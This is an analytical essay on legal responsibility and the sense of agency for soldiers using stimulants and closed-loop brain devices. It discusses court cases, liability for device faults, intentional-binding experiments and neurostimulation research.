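Pressure that falls short of an order is harder to classify. It would not amount to duress under the Rome Statute, which requires a threat of death or serious bodily harm. Some legal systems use a wider test for intoxication. Sudan's Criminal Act of 1991, quoted in the University of Nottingham's *Intoxication*, excuses people who took a drug because of coercion or necessity, or without knowing what it was. A pilot who needs a stimulant to stay awake until landing could arguably plead necessity. American military courts have treated drunkenness as involuntary if a physician prescribed the liquor, a rule the Court of Appeals for the Armed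 Forces quoted from a 1952 decision. By analogy, a pilot might count as involuntarily intoxicated by a prescribed tablet even if nobody pressed him to take it.

What the soldier knew about the drug therefore matters more than how free he felt to refuse it. In *United States v. Rainford* (2025), the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered how much a patient must know to lose the defence. Rainford, a civilian truck driver, had been taking twice the recommended maximum of Adderall, an amphetamine, on his doctor's prescription. He became convinced that his neighbour had molested his daughter, and shot the man ten times. The trial judge told the jury to reject the defence if Rainford knew, or should have known from warnings or experience, of the drug's "possible intoxicating effects". The Tenth Circuit ordered a new trial because jurors could have rejected the defence based only on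 a warning about minor effects. It relied on a 1915 decision that a warning of unconsciousness does not count as a warning of frenzy.

The same reasoning protects a pilot who signed a consent form listing sleeplessness and a racing heart, because he accepted those risks but not the risk of psychosis. That protection weakens once he has reacted badly to the drug. In *United States v. Hensler*, a naval officer charged with fraternising with enlisted personnel blamed a mixture of medication, alcohol and depression. The military appeals court held in 1996 that she could not claim involuntary intoxication for five later episodes, because by then she knew how she reacted to alcohol. A pilot who became paranoid after a test dose and took another before a mission would face the same objection.

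### How soldiers' drug defences have ended

The case of Lieutenant Patrick Burke is the closest thing to a successful go-pill defence. *Army has seen eightfold increase since 2005* (Murphy, 2012) reports that he helped fly a B-1B bomber home from near the Persian Gulf to South Dakota in 19 hours. He took 40 milligrams of military-issued Dexedrine on the way, then went out drinking with his crew. That night he accused a fellow officer and a local woman of plotting to kidnap him, said a character from the television series *24* had warned him, beat the woman, and crashed her car.

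PJ Media's *A Very Peculiar Case* (2011), a column sympathetic to Burke, reports that four military mental-health experts examined him. All four concluded that about 36 hours without sleep, the Dexedrine and the alcohol had together made him delirious, and that he could not appreciate what he was doing or that it was wrong. The judge found him not guilty for lack of mental responsibility. The Air Force filed notice of an appeal, although military law bars the government from appealing an acquittal.

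The verdict shows that a court-martial can excuse a man who became delirious partly because of a stimulant the military issued. It is weak evidence about the stimulant alone, since he had also been drinking and had hardly slept. PJ Media describes no such reaction in his three crewmates, who had the same prescription. It is also hard to predict how the case would have gone if he had pleaded involuntary intoxication, because he had chosen to drink.

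Private George MacDonald had less success. In April 2008 an Army doctor prescribed him the anti-smoking drug Chantix. A month later he stabbed a sleeping recruit to death at Fort Benning, Georgia, inflicting more than fifty wounds on a man he had never met. His experts testified that Chantix had worsened existing psychiatric conditions and brought on a psychotic episode, but a court-martial convicted him of premeditated murder and sentenced him to life without parole.

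The Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces overturned the conviction in 2014 because the trial judge had instructed the jury only on lack of mental responsibility. Jurors might have thought they could acquit only if they found a mental disease. The government argued that MacDonald should have known the risks, since the FDA had issued its third warning about the drug two days before the killing, but the court found no compelling evidence that he was on notice. The evidence against Chantix later weakened, and in 2016 the FDA removed its strongest warning about the drug after a large trial.

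No verdict ever settled whether Chantix excused MacDonald. At his second trial he disavowed any defence based on the drug, pleaded guilty to unpremeditated murder and received 45 years, according to the Army Court of Criminal Appeals' *United States v. MacDonald* (2017). Chantix was not a military enhancement, and the Defense Department had banned it for aircrew and missile crews. But the appeals court's test would apply equally to a soldier who blamed a go pill.

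### Reduced capacity and lighter sentences

Burke and Rainford both had evidence of delusions. The effects of stimulants found in laboratory studies are much milder: poor choices in card games, less systematic searching, and perhaps overconfidence on modafinil. Under the uncontested part of the jury instructions in *Rainford*, such impairment is no excuse, because intoxication that merely "clouds reason and judgment" is not enough. An air force would have no use for an enhancement that caused delirium at normal doses, so the drugs it keeps in service are unlikely to provide this defence except to someone who reacts unusually.

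Milder impairment can still reduce the crime or the punishment. In England, diminished responsibility turns murder into manslaughter if a recognised medical condition substantially impaired the defendant's understanding, judgment or self-control. Voluntary intoxication alone doesn't qualify. American courts-martial allow evidence of a mental condition to show that the accused did not premeditate. The difference in punishment can be large, as MacDonald's two sentences suggest, although the second followed a guilty plea.

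The Rome Statute has no equivalent partial defence, but the ICC's procedural rules list substantially diminished mental capacity as a reason for a lighter sentence. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia said in 2001 that forced intoxication might reduce a sentence, but that choosing to drink or take drugs where violence is normal and people carry weapons makes the offence worse. German military law likewise rules out a lighter sentence on this ground for soldiers who intoxicated themselves before committing a military offence.

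A soldier whose superiors pressured him to take a stimulant has a good claim to leniency under this approach. He did not seek intoxication, and he took the drug to do his job. A sentencing judge can also weigh career pressure and an exhausting roster, neither of which fits easily into a test of whether he took the tablet voluntarily. For most drugged soldiers who are guilty of an offence, the drug is likely to make a difference mainly at sentencing.

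### When a device goes wrong

The legal result for a brain device depends on which part of the offence the fault removes.

If stimulation jerks the operator's hand onto the firing button, he has not acted. Closed-loop devices could malfunction in this way. *Closed-Loop Brain Devices in Offender Rehabilitation* (Ligthart, Kooijmans and colleagues, 2021) compares erratic stimulation to the onset of epilepsy.

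If a headset hides a bus from the operator, he acts without knowing an important fact. His mental capacity is intact, so his defence is mistake of fact. At the ICC, that would normally be enough to excuse him. A court-martial trying him for neglect would also have to decide whether a reasonable operator would have checked another feed.

A device that changes a soldier's mood is a much harder case. If stimulation makes him aggressive and he fires knowing that the passengers are civilians, *Kingston* suggests that his intent still counts as intent. If the change was extreme enough to destroy his capacity, he would have a defence in principle, but the existing rules were not written with brain stimulation in mind. Involuntary intoxication in American military law requires him to have ingested something, so he would have to argue that the stimulation caused a severe mental disease or defect,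 or persuade the court to extend the rule. The ICC has more room because the Rome Statute lets its judges consider grounds for excluding responsibility beyond those it lists.

Some device faults only remove a benefit the device provided. Ligthart and colleagues imagine a convicted sex offender whose device suppresses his arousal until it fails and he reoffends. They propose comparing his capacity before he had the device with his capacity after the failure. If the failure only returned him to his earlier level, and that level was enough for full responsibility, he has no new excuse. But they recognise that a person who reasonably relied on the device may be worse off than before he had it, because he cannot predict how his own mind will behave.

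That second argument is stronger for a soldier. If an attention stimulator cuts out in the operator's 22nd hour, he returns to his natural state of exhaustion. But his commander might never have assigned him such a long shift without the stimulator. Comparing him with his unaided self would ignore how other people arranged his work around the device.

### Is wearing the device a prior fault?

A prosecutor might answer all these defences by arguing that the operator chose to wear the headset. This argument is based on cases like that of Emil Decina, an American driver who knew he was prone to seizures, had one at the wheel and killed four children. In 1956 New York's highest court ruled that prosecutors could charge him because he had been conscious when he decided to drive.

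Rainey (2024) argues in *An Anticipatory Approach to Ethico-Legal Implications of Future Neurotechnology* that choosing a device is different from choosing the mental states it then produces. He imagines two drivers who collide while wearing stimulators meant to improve concentration. One says he cannot be at fault because he took extra care by wearing the device. The other says he was not in control because the device was altering his brain. Both chose the device for the same good reason, but neither then had any say in when or how strongly it stimulated him. Rainey thinks much depends on whether the effects were foreseeable.

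Foreseeability is a workable test for soldiers if courts apply it as specifically as the Tenth Circuit did to drug warnings. An operator who knows that his headset has twice hidden an active feed and wears it again without telling anyone resembles Decina, but one who was told only that it might cause headaches does not. If he was ordered to wear it, he has even less prior fault, unless he concealed a problem that would have led his superiors to withdraw it. At the ICC, the prosecution would also have to connect his choice to wear the headset to a foreseeable crime, and showing that he knew electronics sometimes fail would not be enough.

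Ligthart and colleagues distinguish devices that act on their own from devices that keep the user informed. If a headset warns an operator that his attention is failing and he ignores it, he should answer for that decision. If it fails to warn him because of an unforeseeable fault, they think he should be less accountable.

### Who else answers

Obeying orders rarely transfers guilt from a soldier to his superior. Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, an order excuses a soldier only if he had a legal duty to obey it, he did not know it was unlawful, and it was not manifestly unlawful. An order to swallow a pill or wear a headset cannot by itself excuse an attack on civilians, because it is not an order to attack them.

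**The commander** is guilty under Article 25 if he orders a crime or commits one through somebody else, even if that person is not criminally responsible. An officer who drugs a soldier into delirium so that he will massacre villagers is therefore guilty even if the soldier is excused. But an officer who issues stimulants to keep a crew awake normally intends no crime. Article 28 also makes commanders liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by their forces that they knew about or should have known about, but an operator's innocent mistake is not a crime. A commander who ignored warnings about a drug could more realistically be punished for a national offence such as dereliction of duty.

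**The prescribing doctor** would be an accomplice to a war crime only if he meant to help someone commit it. His more likely fault is negligence, such as prescribing too much or ignoring signs of psychosis. In *Rainford*, an expert for the defence blamed the doctor for both. Military doctors are harder to sue. Since 1950 the US Supreme Court has barred service members from suing the government over injuries connected with their service. Congress has let them claim compensation for malpractice in military hospitals since 2019, but that scheme doesn't cover civilians bombed by a drugged pilot.

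**The manufacturer** may have to pay for a defective product or an inadequate warning. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Convicted of murder, soldier blames anti-smoking drug* reported that more than 2,000 people had joined lawsuits over Chantix, and that settlements had cost its maker, Pfizer, at least $299 million. A company that builds headsets to military order is better protected. Under a 1988 Supreme Court decision, it can escape liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the company disclosed any dangers it knew about that the government did not. The ICC cannot prosecute the company because it tries only natural persons.

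Under the 1907 Hague Convention and Additional Protocol I, the state is responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do in breach of those treaties, and must pay compensation if the case demands it. The Rome Statute does not change that responsibility, so the state can be liable even when every individual is innocent. Victims may struggle to collect compensation, because states are generally immune from suit in foreign courts and American law bars most claims arising from combat.

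### Does a responsibility gap remain?

Lloyd and Lambert (2026), in *Neurotechnology & the law*, see "profound gaps" in the law on military neurotechnology, including on command responsibility and criminal liability. The strike on the bus shows how an ICC prosecutor could be left with nobody to charge. The operator did not know that the bus was there, the colonel did not know that the headset would hide it, and the engineers intended no harm. The colonel would not be liable through command responsibility either, because that requires a crime by a subordinate and the operator is innocent.

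That is a gap in criminal liability, but ordinary equipment can create one too. A radar fault can kill civilians without making anyone a war criminal, and most people accept that some deaths in war are accidents. A responsibility gap in the stricter sense exists only if nobody can fairly be held responsible. If the engineers knew how often the headset hid an active feed and didn't tell the colonel, or if she knew and sent the crew up anyway, somebody is to blame. The problem is then a lack of suitable offences, or of willingness to use them.

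Self-learning devices make a real gap in responsibility more plausible. Ligthart and colleagues point out that liability for somebody else's act usually requires being able to control the act and accepting that it might happen, and that even the maker may not foresee how such a device will adapt. One reply is that fielding a device whose behaviour nobody can predict is a blameworthy choice. That is convincing if testing was poor or the device could change itself without limit, but less so if the military tested the headset thoroughly, restricted what it could learn, and still met a failure that no reasonable test would have revealed. The state might then compensate the passengers' families, but no individual would deserve punishment.

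## Can an operator's sense of control be measured, and does it show real control?

Psychologists can measure a person's sense of control, but only roughly, and mostly as an average over many people or actions. This sense is a poor guide to who controlled an outcome. In experiments, people have claimed control of a cursor that was moving at random and disowned movements that their own brain signals had produced. An operator who testifies that he, or his headset, was in control may therefore be sincere but wrong.

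### Feeling, judgment and actual control

The sense of agency is the feeling of causing and controlling one's actions and their effects. *How using brain-machine interfaces influences the human sense of agency* (Caspar, De Beir and colleagues, 2021) divides it in two. The *feeling of agency* is the experience of doing something, which a person has without thinking about it, as when reaching for a cup. A *judgment of agency* is a person's answer when asked whether they caused an outcome. The answer may depend on the feeling, but also on what the person knows about the machine or wants others to believe.

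An operator has actual control of a weapon when his commands cause its behaviour. An engineer can test this without asking him anything, by varying his commands and checking whether the weapon's behaviour changes with them. Suppose an operator presses "approve" just as a drone left in automatic mode fires by itself. He feels that he fired the missile and will say so afterwards, but it would have launched without him.

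### Intentional binding

People can understate their control in a rating to avoid blame, so psychologists wanted a measure that people would not know how to fake. The usual one is *intentional binding*, the tendency to judge a voluntary act and its effect to be closer together in time than they are. In *Voluntary action and conscious awareness*, Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras (2002) found that people judged their voluntary movements to have happened later than they did, and the effects earlier. When a magnetic pulse to the brain caused a similar movement, people judged the two events to be further apart than they were.

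In the classic method, a person watches a clock hand and reports where it stood at each event. The following figures, in thousandths of a second (ms), are invented:

1. An operator presses a key that does nothing. On average he places the press 5 ms too early.
2. He hears a tone without pressing anything, and places it 10 ms too late.
3. He presses the key and it produces the tone 250 ms later. Now he places the press 15 ms too late and the tone 35 ms too early.
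4. After subtracting his usual errors, the press has moved 20 ms towards the tone and the tone 45 ms towards the press. The binding is 65 ms.

In many newer experiments, people estimate the gap between an action and its effect in milliseconds instead of reading a clock, and a shorter estimate counts as a stronger feeling of agency. People are bad at this, so a single estimate means little, and researchers compare averages from different conditions.

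### Asking people directly

Experimenters can instead ask people directly about their sense of control, usually for a yes or no, or a number on a scale, after each action or block of actions. Questionnaires cover more topics. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* (Richter, 2026) describes one that Schönau and colleagues developed for users of neural devices, most of them patients. It covers responsibility, privacy, authenticity and trust. Its questions include whether the movements that the device helps to produce feel intentional, and "Do you trust yourself when you are using the device?"

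Questions like these can reveal experiences that no timing task would detect, such as the self-estrangement some patients report under brain stimulation. But the answers are hard to interpret. Richter points out that a patient may take autonomy to mean independence while the investigator means self-determination, and that two scholars interpreted the same patient's case in terms of different values. The trust question would also be a poor test for a weapons operator on modafinil, because an overconfident operator would answer yes.

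Richter proposes separating operational, strategic and moral autonomy, and thinks a device can take over some of the first two without threatening the third. That may be true of a stimulator that steadies a patient's hand, but it is doubtful for the headset in the 40-second case. Dimming a feed is a low-level task, yet it removed the bus from view, and the moral decision depended on knowing the bus was there.

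### The same button under more automation

In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) tested how automation affects both kinds of measure. Thirteen people from the French aerospace laboratory, none with particular flying expertise, supervised a simulated aircraft. When another aircraft appeared on their path, the participant or the automation had to choose a new heading, dial it in and press a button to engage it. A message then showed whether the conflict was over, and participants estimated the delay between the button press and the message.

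At the lowest level of automation, the participant chose the heading, dialled it in and pressed the button. At the second level, the computer chose the heading, and at the third it also dialled it in, so the participant only pressed the button. At the highest level, the computer pressed the button too, and the participant estimated the delay from a light and a sound. With each increase in automation, participants' estimates of the delay grew longer and their ratings of how far they had caused the manoeuvre fell. The two measures were strongly correlated, with an average correlation of −0.84.

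In the three conditions with a button press, the final act was identical, but people felt less like the cause when they had contributed less to the decision before it. That fits Roff and Moyes's point about firing when a computer prompts it. An air force could use the method to find out which of two consoles makes its crews feel less like the cause of their actions.

The experiment was small, though, with nine trials per person at each level of automation. Automation reliably affected the estimates when the real delay was 1,500 or 2,250 ms, but not when it was 750 ms. People with less to do may also pay more attention to the passing of time, which could lengthen their estimates regardless of how much control they feel. The researchers also didn't test whether a stronger feeling of agency makes anyone a better supervisor. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* (2021) mentions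 a proposal that losing this feeling is one reason operators fail to take over when automation breaks down. That is plausible, but having had nothing to do could cause both the loss of feeling and the failure to take over.

### Control felt where the machine acted

Brain interfaces make it easy to study the sense of control separately from real control, because the experimenter can secretly change what the machine does with the user's brain signals. In *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions*, Evans, Gale and colleagues (2015) trained 15 people to move a cursor left or right by imagining clasping their left or right hand. After each attempt, participants said whether they had felt in control.

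| What the cursor did | Attempts on which people felt in control |
|---|---|
| Obeyed at once | 84% |
| Obeyed after 3.75 seconds | 58% |
| Went the opposite way | 20–34%, depending on the delay |
| Moved at random | 39% |

On the random trials nobody had any control, but people tended to claim it if the cursor happened to move in the direction they wanted more than about 65 percent of the time. They were judging by the result, since how well the software had read their brain signals explained almost none of the remaining variation in their answers.

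The reversed trials show the opposite mistake. Participants seldom felt that they were moving the cursor, because it went where they did not want it to go. But it depended on their brain signals as much as ever, and imagining the other hand would have sent it the other way.

Serino, Bockbrader and colleagues (2022), in *Sense of Agency for intracortical brain machine interfaces*, found both mistakes in one man. He was paralysed from the neck down and had used a brain implant for two years. Software decoded the hand movement he was attempting, and electrodes on his forearm stimulated the muscles to perform it. A screen hid his real hand and showed a virtual one in its place. In one experiment, the researchers sometimes made the real hand, the virtual hand or both do the opposite of what he had commanded.

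He always said he was in control when his real hand and the hand on the screen both moved as he intended, and said so only 8 percent of the time when neither did. His answers were far less reliable when the two hands moved differently. When his real hand moved as he intended but the screen showed the opposite, he denied being in control 31 percent of the time. When his real hand did the opposite but the screen showed the movement he intended, he said he was in control 52 percent of the time.

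Bertoni, Noel and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed these conflicting trials in *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity*. They found that the timing of a slow rhythm in the man's motor cortex, in the half-second before the movement, helped to predict whether he would say he had made it. He had not yet seen or felt the movement, so his judgment of who had moved the hand depended partly on the state his brain happened to be in beforehand.

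The real hand influenced this man's answers somewhat more than the screen did. A drone operator learns about the drone only through displays, so in that respect he is more like the people with the cursor.

### When the feeling is informative

Caspar and De Beir's team got a more encouraging result with a robotic hand that pressed a key when users imagined moving their own hand. In the second of their two experiments, the software was about 60 percent accurate; guessing would have given 50. Nobody told the participants their scores, but those with better scores tended to feel more in control. The correlations were modest, at about 0.44 in the first experiment and 0.30 in the second.

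These results probably differ from those of the cursor experiment because these people saw what the robotic hand really did. A person with an accurate display can learn how well the machine follows his commands, so his feeling of control is some evidence of real control. If the display is misleading, his feeling depends on what he is shown. An operator's own sense of control is therefore least reliable when he uses a closed-loop headset that filters the screen.

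Caspar and colleagues also reported that binding was as strong with the robotic hand as with the person's own, and concluded that people can feel agency without moving their muscles. Their figures support this less well than the overall average suggests. With the robotic hand, the 27 participants gave longer estimates for the shortest delays (290 ms against 210) and shorter ones for the longest delays (541 ms against 624), and these differences cancelled out in the average. A simpler explanation is that people guessed nearer the middle of the range when using the robotic hand. They always did that task second and rated themselves about twice as tired after it. The study also had no condition in which the hand moved without the participant intending it, as the researchers acknowledged, so it can't show how much agency people felt.

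### Acting under orders

A person's feeling of agency can also shrink without interference from a machine. Caspar, Christensen and colleagues (2016), in *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain*, put volunteers in pairs and let one earn extra money by pressing a key that harmed the other. In some pairs the key took the partner's money, and in others it gave a painful electric shock. The partners later swapped roles, so everyone knew what the harm was like. In one condition the volunteer chose freely, and in the other an experimenter stood beside her and told her which key to press. Each press produced a tone 200, 500 or 800 ms later.

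Volunteers who chose freely estimated the gap at 370 ms on average, while those under orders estimated it at 437 ms. In a second experiment, the averages were 366 and 424.5 ms. Estimates under orders were much like those for passive movements. In the second experiment, people rated their responsibility at 87 percent when they chose and 35 percent when they obeyed, and their brains responded less strongly to the tone when they obeyed.

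The volunteers still pressed the key themselves, and they could have pressed the other one despite the order. Their reduced feeling of control shows that "only obeying orders" can honestly describe how it felt, but not that they were unable to refuse.

Military service seems to change this pattern. In *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020) repeated the shock experiment with 38 first-year officer cadets in Belgium and 39 civilian students. The students, as usual, felt less agency when obeying than when choosing freely. The cadets showed no such difference, because their feeling of agency was already weak when they chose freely. In a second experiment, privates resembled the new cadets, but senior cadets with about five years of officer training resembled the civilians.

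The researchers suggest that learning to obey weakens the feeling of agency and that learning to be accountable restores it. They compared different people at a single point in time, so they could not observe these changes, and the senior cadets were much better educated than the privates. Selection is not an obvious explanation for the result, because the first-year cadets who stayed in the military had a weaker feeling of agency than those who left.

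Giving orders also seems to reduce a person's sense of agency. *Only giving orders* (2018) reports that commanders felt less agency than people who chose and acted for themselves. This is a good reason not to make responsibility depend on the feeling, because a harmful order might then leave neither the commander nor the soldier fully responsible.

### Does binding measure intention at all?

Critics of intentional binding argue that the brain perceives any two events as closer in time if it takes them to be cause and effect. A key press and the tone it produces would then seem closer whether or not anybody meant to press the key. *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action*, an experiment led by Keisuke Suzuki and Warrick Roseboom, tested this in virtual reality by matching what people saw and heard in scenes with and without an intentional action. Binding was equally large in both. According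 to NeuroBanter's *Intentional binding without intentional action* (2019), the effect might therefore not reflect intentions at all.

Other findings support this. Desantis, Hughes and Waszak (2012), in *Intentional Binding Is Driven by the Mere Presence of an Action*, found that binding was the same whether or not people could predict which effect their action would have. *A Bayesian psychophysics model of sense of agency* presents a mathematical model that reproduces both the usual binding and its reversal under magnetic stimulation. The model is based on people's beliefs about cause and the unreliability of their senses, and gives intention no special role.

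Defenders can reply that intention may still add to the effect. *The developmental profile of temporal binding* treats causation as necessary and sufficient for the effect, but notes that some studies of adults found stronger binding for a person's own actions than for someone else's, while others did not. In the scanner experiment of *Attribution of Intentional Causation Influences the Perception of Observed Movements*, people judged a gap to be 542 ms long if they thought a movement was intentional and 560 ms if they did not. This result helps the defenders less than it seems to, because participants were only watching the movements, and a measure that responds to someone else's intention is not a clean measure of one's own control.

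The experiments on obedience are better evidence for the defenders. The key caused the tone just as reliably under orders as when people chose, yet binding was weaker. Critics could answer that people saw the order as a rival cause. *Only giving orders* concluded that the effect was not just a result of hearing an extra instruction, but that conclusion does not rule out the critics' answer. On balance, binding seems to measure mainly how strongly a person perceives one event as causing another, and the person's intention may strengthen that perception a little.

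Enhancing an operator may also change the measure itself. Caspar and Lo Bue's team note that dopamine is crucial to the perception of time, and both modafinil and dextroamphetamine affect dopamine. A pilot's time estimates might therefore change after he takes either drug, even if his feeling of control does not. *Predicting the Sensory Consequences of Self-Generated Actions* describes an experiment in which magnetic stimulation of a brain region involved in planning movements altered binding directly. If an operator's score changed while he was wearing a stimulator, nobody could tell whether his sense of agency had changed or only his sense of time.

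### Artificial intelligence and the decision before the act

*Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that research has concentrated on movements and their effects and neglected how people form decisions, which is where generative AI influences them. It proposes studying "decision-level agency" separately. This matters for the man in the headset. When he presses the button, the drone fires and the truck explodes. His binding and his ratings could both be normal even though he never saw the bus, because neither measures whether he saw it.

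*Rethinking personhood and agency* (2026) suggests that people may feel less agency as AI systems seem more like agents. Direct evidence is scarce, and none of it seems to come from people taking advice about targets. In *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* (2026), which studied pairs who had to coordinate their movements, binding reflected how much agency people felt when their partner was human, but not when it was a computer. The close match between binding and ratings in the French flight simulator may therefore not extend to machines that behave like partners.

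### Certifying an interface

An air force should not certify a headset on the basis that its users feel in control. A manufacturer could strengthen that feeling by making the display smoother and more agreeable, without giving the user any more control.

A better test would measure whether users notice when they lose control. Testers would secretly make the machine depart from the user's commands on some trials and record how often users still claimed the result as their own. The paralysed man would pass when the screen matched his hand, since he claimed 100 percent of the movements in which both did what he intended and 8 percent of those in which neither did. He would fail when the two differed, since he claimed 69 percent of the movements in one kind of mismatch and 52 percent in the other. For a filtering headset, testers would hide important feeds on some trials and ask users whether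 they had seen everything they needed. If users were equally confident with and without the missing feed, the headset should not be used with weapons.

Almost no standard methods exist for measuring an operator's sense of control. *Hybrid brain-robot interfaces for enhancing mobility* (2023) notes that measurements of agency in work with robots are still scarce and that most evaluations rely on questionnaires.

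### Detecting a disengaged operator

Binding is unsuitable for monitoring someone at work. A stable average requires many interval estimates, and an operator can't keep stopping to make them. The effects of an operator's actions also come too late. The longest delay in the French simulator was 2.25 seconds, while the bomb at Tarnak Farm took 22 seconds to fall. The console could play a tone after each press instead, but this would measure the operator's sense of control over the tone rather than over the weapon.

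A low score would be ambiguous in any case. Seghezzi, Parés-Pujolràs and Haggard (2025), in *Intentional binding decreases during learning*, found that binding fell under some conditions as people got better at a task, so a falling score might mean boredom or skill. Reading the sense of control from the brain is currently no better. Serino and colleagues could predict the paralysed man's answers from electrodes in his motor cortex, but mostly because the signals reflected what he had just seen and felt. With that removed, the signals explained about 3 percent of the variation in his answers.

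Supervisors would learn more from what an operator does. They can record whether he opens the second feed, how often he rejects the software's advice, and whether he catches the false alarms they insert into a training session.

### Evidence at trial

If a defence lawyer wanted to show that a soldier had no sense of agency when he fired, a laboratory test months later could not establish how he had felt at the time. The experience of doing harm may also alter the result, since *It's Not My Fault* (2012) found weaker binding when people's actions had bad outcomes.

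The differences between conditions are also too small to be much use for judging one person. In the second obedience experiment, the averages under orders and in free choice differed by about 59 ms, but individuals typically differed from the average by 119 to 131 ms. If the scores followed a bell curve, an expert who used one person's average to guess whether he had been obeying orders would be right about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Testing each person in both conditions would help, but about a quarter of people would still show no difference or a difference in the opposite direction.

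Even a perfect measure of the sense of control would not settle the legal question, because an obedient soldier who feels little control over his actions usually still understands what he is doing and knows whether it is wrong. Haggard, who worked on the obedience experiments, said in Discover's *Milgram Revisited* that science can clarify how minds work but society must choose its rules through law.

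Courts could make better use of tests on the device. Suppose 40 other operators had worn the same headset in a simulator, and most had confidently approved strikes without noticing that it had hidden a feed. That would make it easier to believe the accused when he says he saw nothing wrong.

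## Whose decision is it when a device adjusts the brain without the operator's notice?

If a device only keeps the operator awake, and the operator agreed to that, the decision is still his. If it also controls what he sees, he shares the decision with whoever wrote the device's rules, even though he alone presses the button. A device that changed what he wanted would reduce his share further, but no military is known to have one. The evidence that stimulation can alter intentions comes from patients with electrodes in or on their brains, and from volunteers choosing which finger to move.

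### Around the loop

*Closed-loop neuromodulation* (Lu and Miao, 2026), a review from a Chinese air force medical university, divides brain-stimulation loops into four stages, which are sensing, decoding, control and stimulation. The headset in the 40-second case uses much the same loop, except that it changes the operator's screen instead of stimulating his brain. It estimates his workload from his EEG, and a control rule compares the estimate with a target. Under the simplest rule, the headset dims the feed it ranks least important when the estimate exceeds a threshold. It then measures him again and dims another feed if he still seems overloaded.

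Existing medical devices take between 50 milliseconds and more than half a second to deliver stimulation after detecting a signal. A headset that fast could dim a feed before the operator finished reading the alert about the truck.

Inferring a person's state from brain signals is the weakest step. Lu and Miao point out that the brain rhythm some implants use to track Parkinson's symptoms also changes with movement, attention and arousal. Muscle activity and electrical noise contaminate recordings from the scalp, and a person's signals can drift over months.

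Even a good classifier would often intervene when it shouldn't. Suppose the software checks the operator every ten seconds for eight hours, and he is really overloaded at 5 percent of those 2,880 checks. If it classifies 90 percent of overloaded moments and 90 percent of normal ones correctly, it will intervene about 400 times during the shift. In about two-thirds of those cases he won't be overloaded. (The figures are invented.)

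Measuring again doesn't correct this kind of mistake, because the loop checks its results against his brain signals, not against the road. Dimming the feed that shows the bus does reduce his workload, so the headset would count the change as a success.

### Alertness, attention and choice

A closed-loop device could restore the operator's alertness, select what he sees or attends to, or bias his decision. The evidence for these three effects varies widely.

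Closed-loop devices can change what a brain does. *Epilepsy and Neuromodulation* describes a trial of 191 patients with an implant that detects abnormal activity and sends a pulse to stop the seizure from spreading. Seizures fell by 37.9 percent in patients who received the pulses and by 17.3 percent in those who received a sham treatment. In healthy people, the best results are for memory. Lu and Miao report that sounds timed to the slow brain waves of deep sleep improved later recall in several laboratories, but they found fewer and less consistent studies of attention. A headset that senses drowsiness and stimulates the brain to keep the wearer awake is therefore plausible but unproven. The ICRC's *Warfare at the speed of thought* (2025) also describes two-way interfaces for healthy soldiers as theoretical, though it says better situational awareness could help them spare civilians.

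A system that chooses what the operator sees is much less speculative than one that adjusts the brain unnoticed. Researchers have already used brain and body signals to trigger assistance for people operating simulated drones, and ordinary software ranks and hides information without reading brain signals.

Although nobody has shown that a closed-loop device can influence a healthy person's important decisions, researchers have used electrical and magnetic brain stimulation to produce or bias simpler intentions since the 1960s.

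### Urges, movements and explanations

In *Physical Control of the Mind* (1969), the Yale physiologist José Delgado described passing current through an electrode in a patient's brain, after which the patient turned and moved as if searching for something. This happened six times over two days. Each time, the patient considered the movement spontaneous and gave a reason for it, such as looking for slippers or having heard a noise. Delgado could not tell whether the patient was inventing reasons for a movement they had not chosen or responding sensibly to a hallucination caused by the current.

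For *Functional organization of human supplementary motor cortex studied by electrical stimulation* (1991), Itzhak Fried and colleagues stimulated the supplementary motor area in 13 epilepsy patients. This area, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, helps to prepare movements. Some patients felt an urge to move, and with enough current the movement followed. Discover describes the urges as irrepressible and seemingly beyond the patients' own will. Such urges are uncommon. In a later series of 452 stimulations in this part of the brain, only two produced an urge without movement.

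In 2009 Michel Desmurget and colleagues reported on seven patients who were awake during brain surgery. Stimulating the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, made the patients want to move a hand or foot, or to speak. With a stronger current, they believed they had moved or spoken, although recordings showed no muscle activity, and one asked what he had said. Stimulating the premotor cortex, further forward, moved their limbs or mouths, but they denied having moved.

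*Focal transcranial magnetic stimulation and response bias in a forced-choice task* (Brasil-Neto and colleagues, 1992) reports the experiment closest to a real choice. Healthy volunteers lifted either index finger, choosing which one only when they heard the magnetic coil click. When the pulse reached the motor area on one side of the brain, they more often chose the hand on the opposite side, without being aware of the bias. The bias appeared mainly when they responded within 200 milliseconds and vanished when they took longer.

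That limit is reassuring for an operator who has 40 seconds to decide, because it suggests that a magnetic pulse can bias a reflex-like choice more easily than a considered one. These experiments also gave no one a reason to prefer one movement to another. But the case of Delgado's patient suggests that people can be wrong about why they acted, as well as about whether they were in control.

### The patient at the funeral

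Changing someone's mood for hours is a more realistic way to influence an important decision than sending a pulse to his motor cortex. Lu and Miao describe a patient with severe depression whose implant stimulated one part of the brain whenever it detected a particular pattern of activity in another, the amygdala, which is involved in emotion. The depression lifted quickly and did not return. This was a single patient, and the treatment did what the patient wanted.

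Richter discusses Schönau and colleagues' fictional patient Cora, who has a similar implant. Cora goes to a funeral and feels sad, as she should, but the implant has no information about the funeral and may correct her sadness. Better sensors might not solve this, because ordinary grief and clinical depression are hard to tell apart in the brain, and psychiatrists themselves disagree about the boundary. The American psychiatric manual excluded recent bereavement from major depression until 2013.

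A headset that reduced anxiety would create the same problem for a weapons operator. He may be anxious because he is exhausted, or because he has half noticed a bus. If it is the bus, his anxiety ought to make him look again, but the headset would calm him either way. The headset would then have biased his decision, even though it was meant only to steady him.

Some patients notice that something is wrong. People with Parkinson's disease have said that deep brain stimulation, which uses implanted electrodes, made them feel like a robot or an "electric doll". According to *Losing Meaning*, researchers dispute how often stimulation causes such changes.

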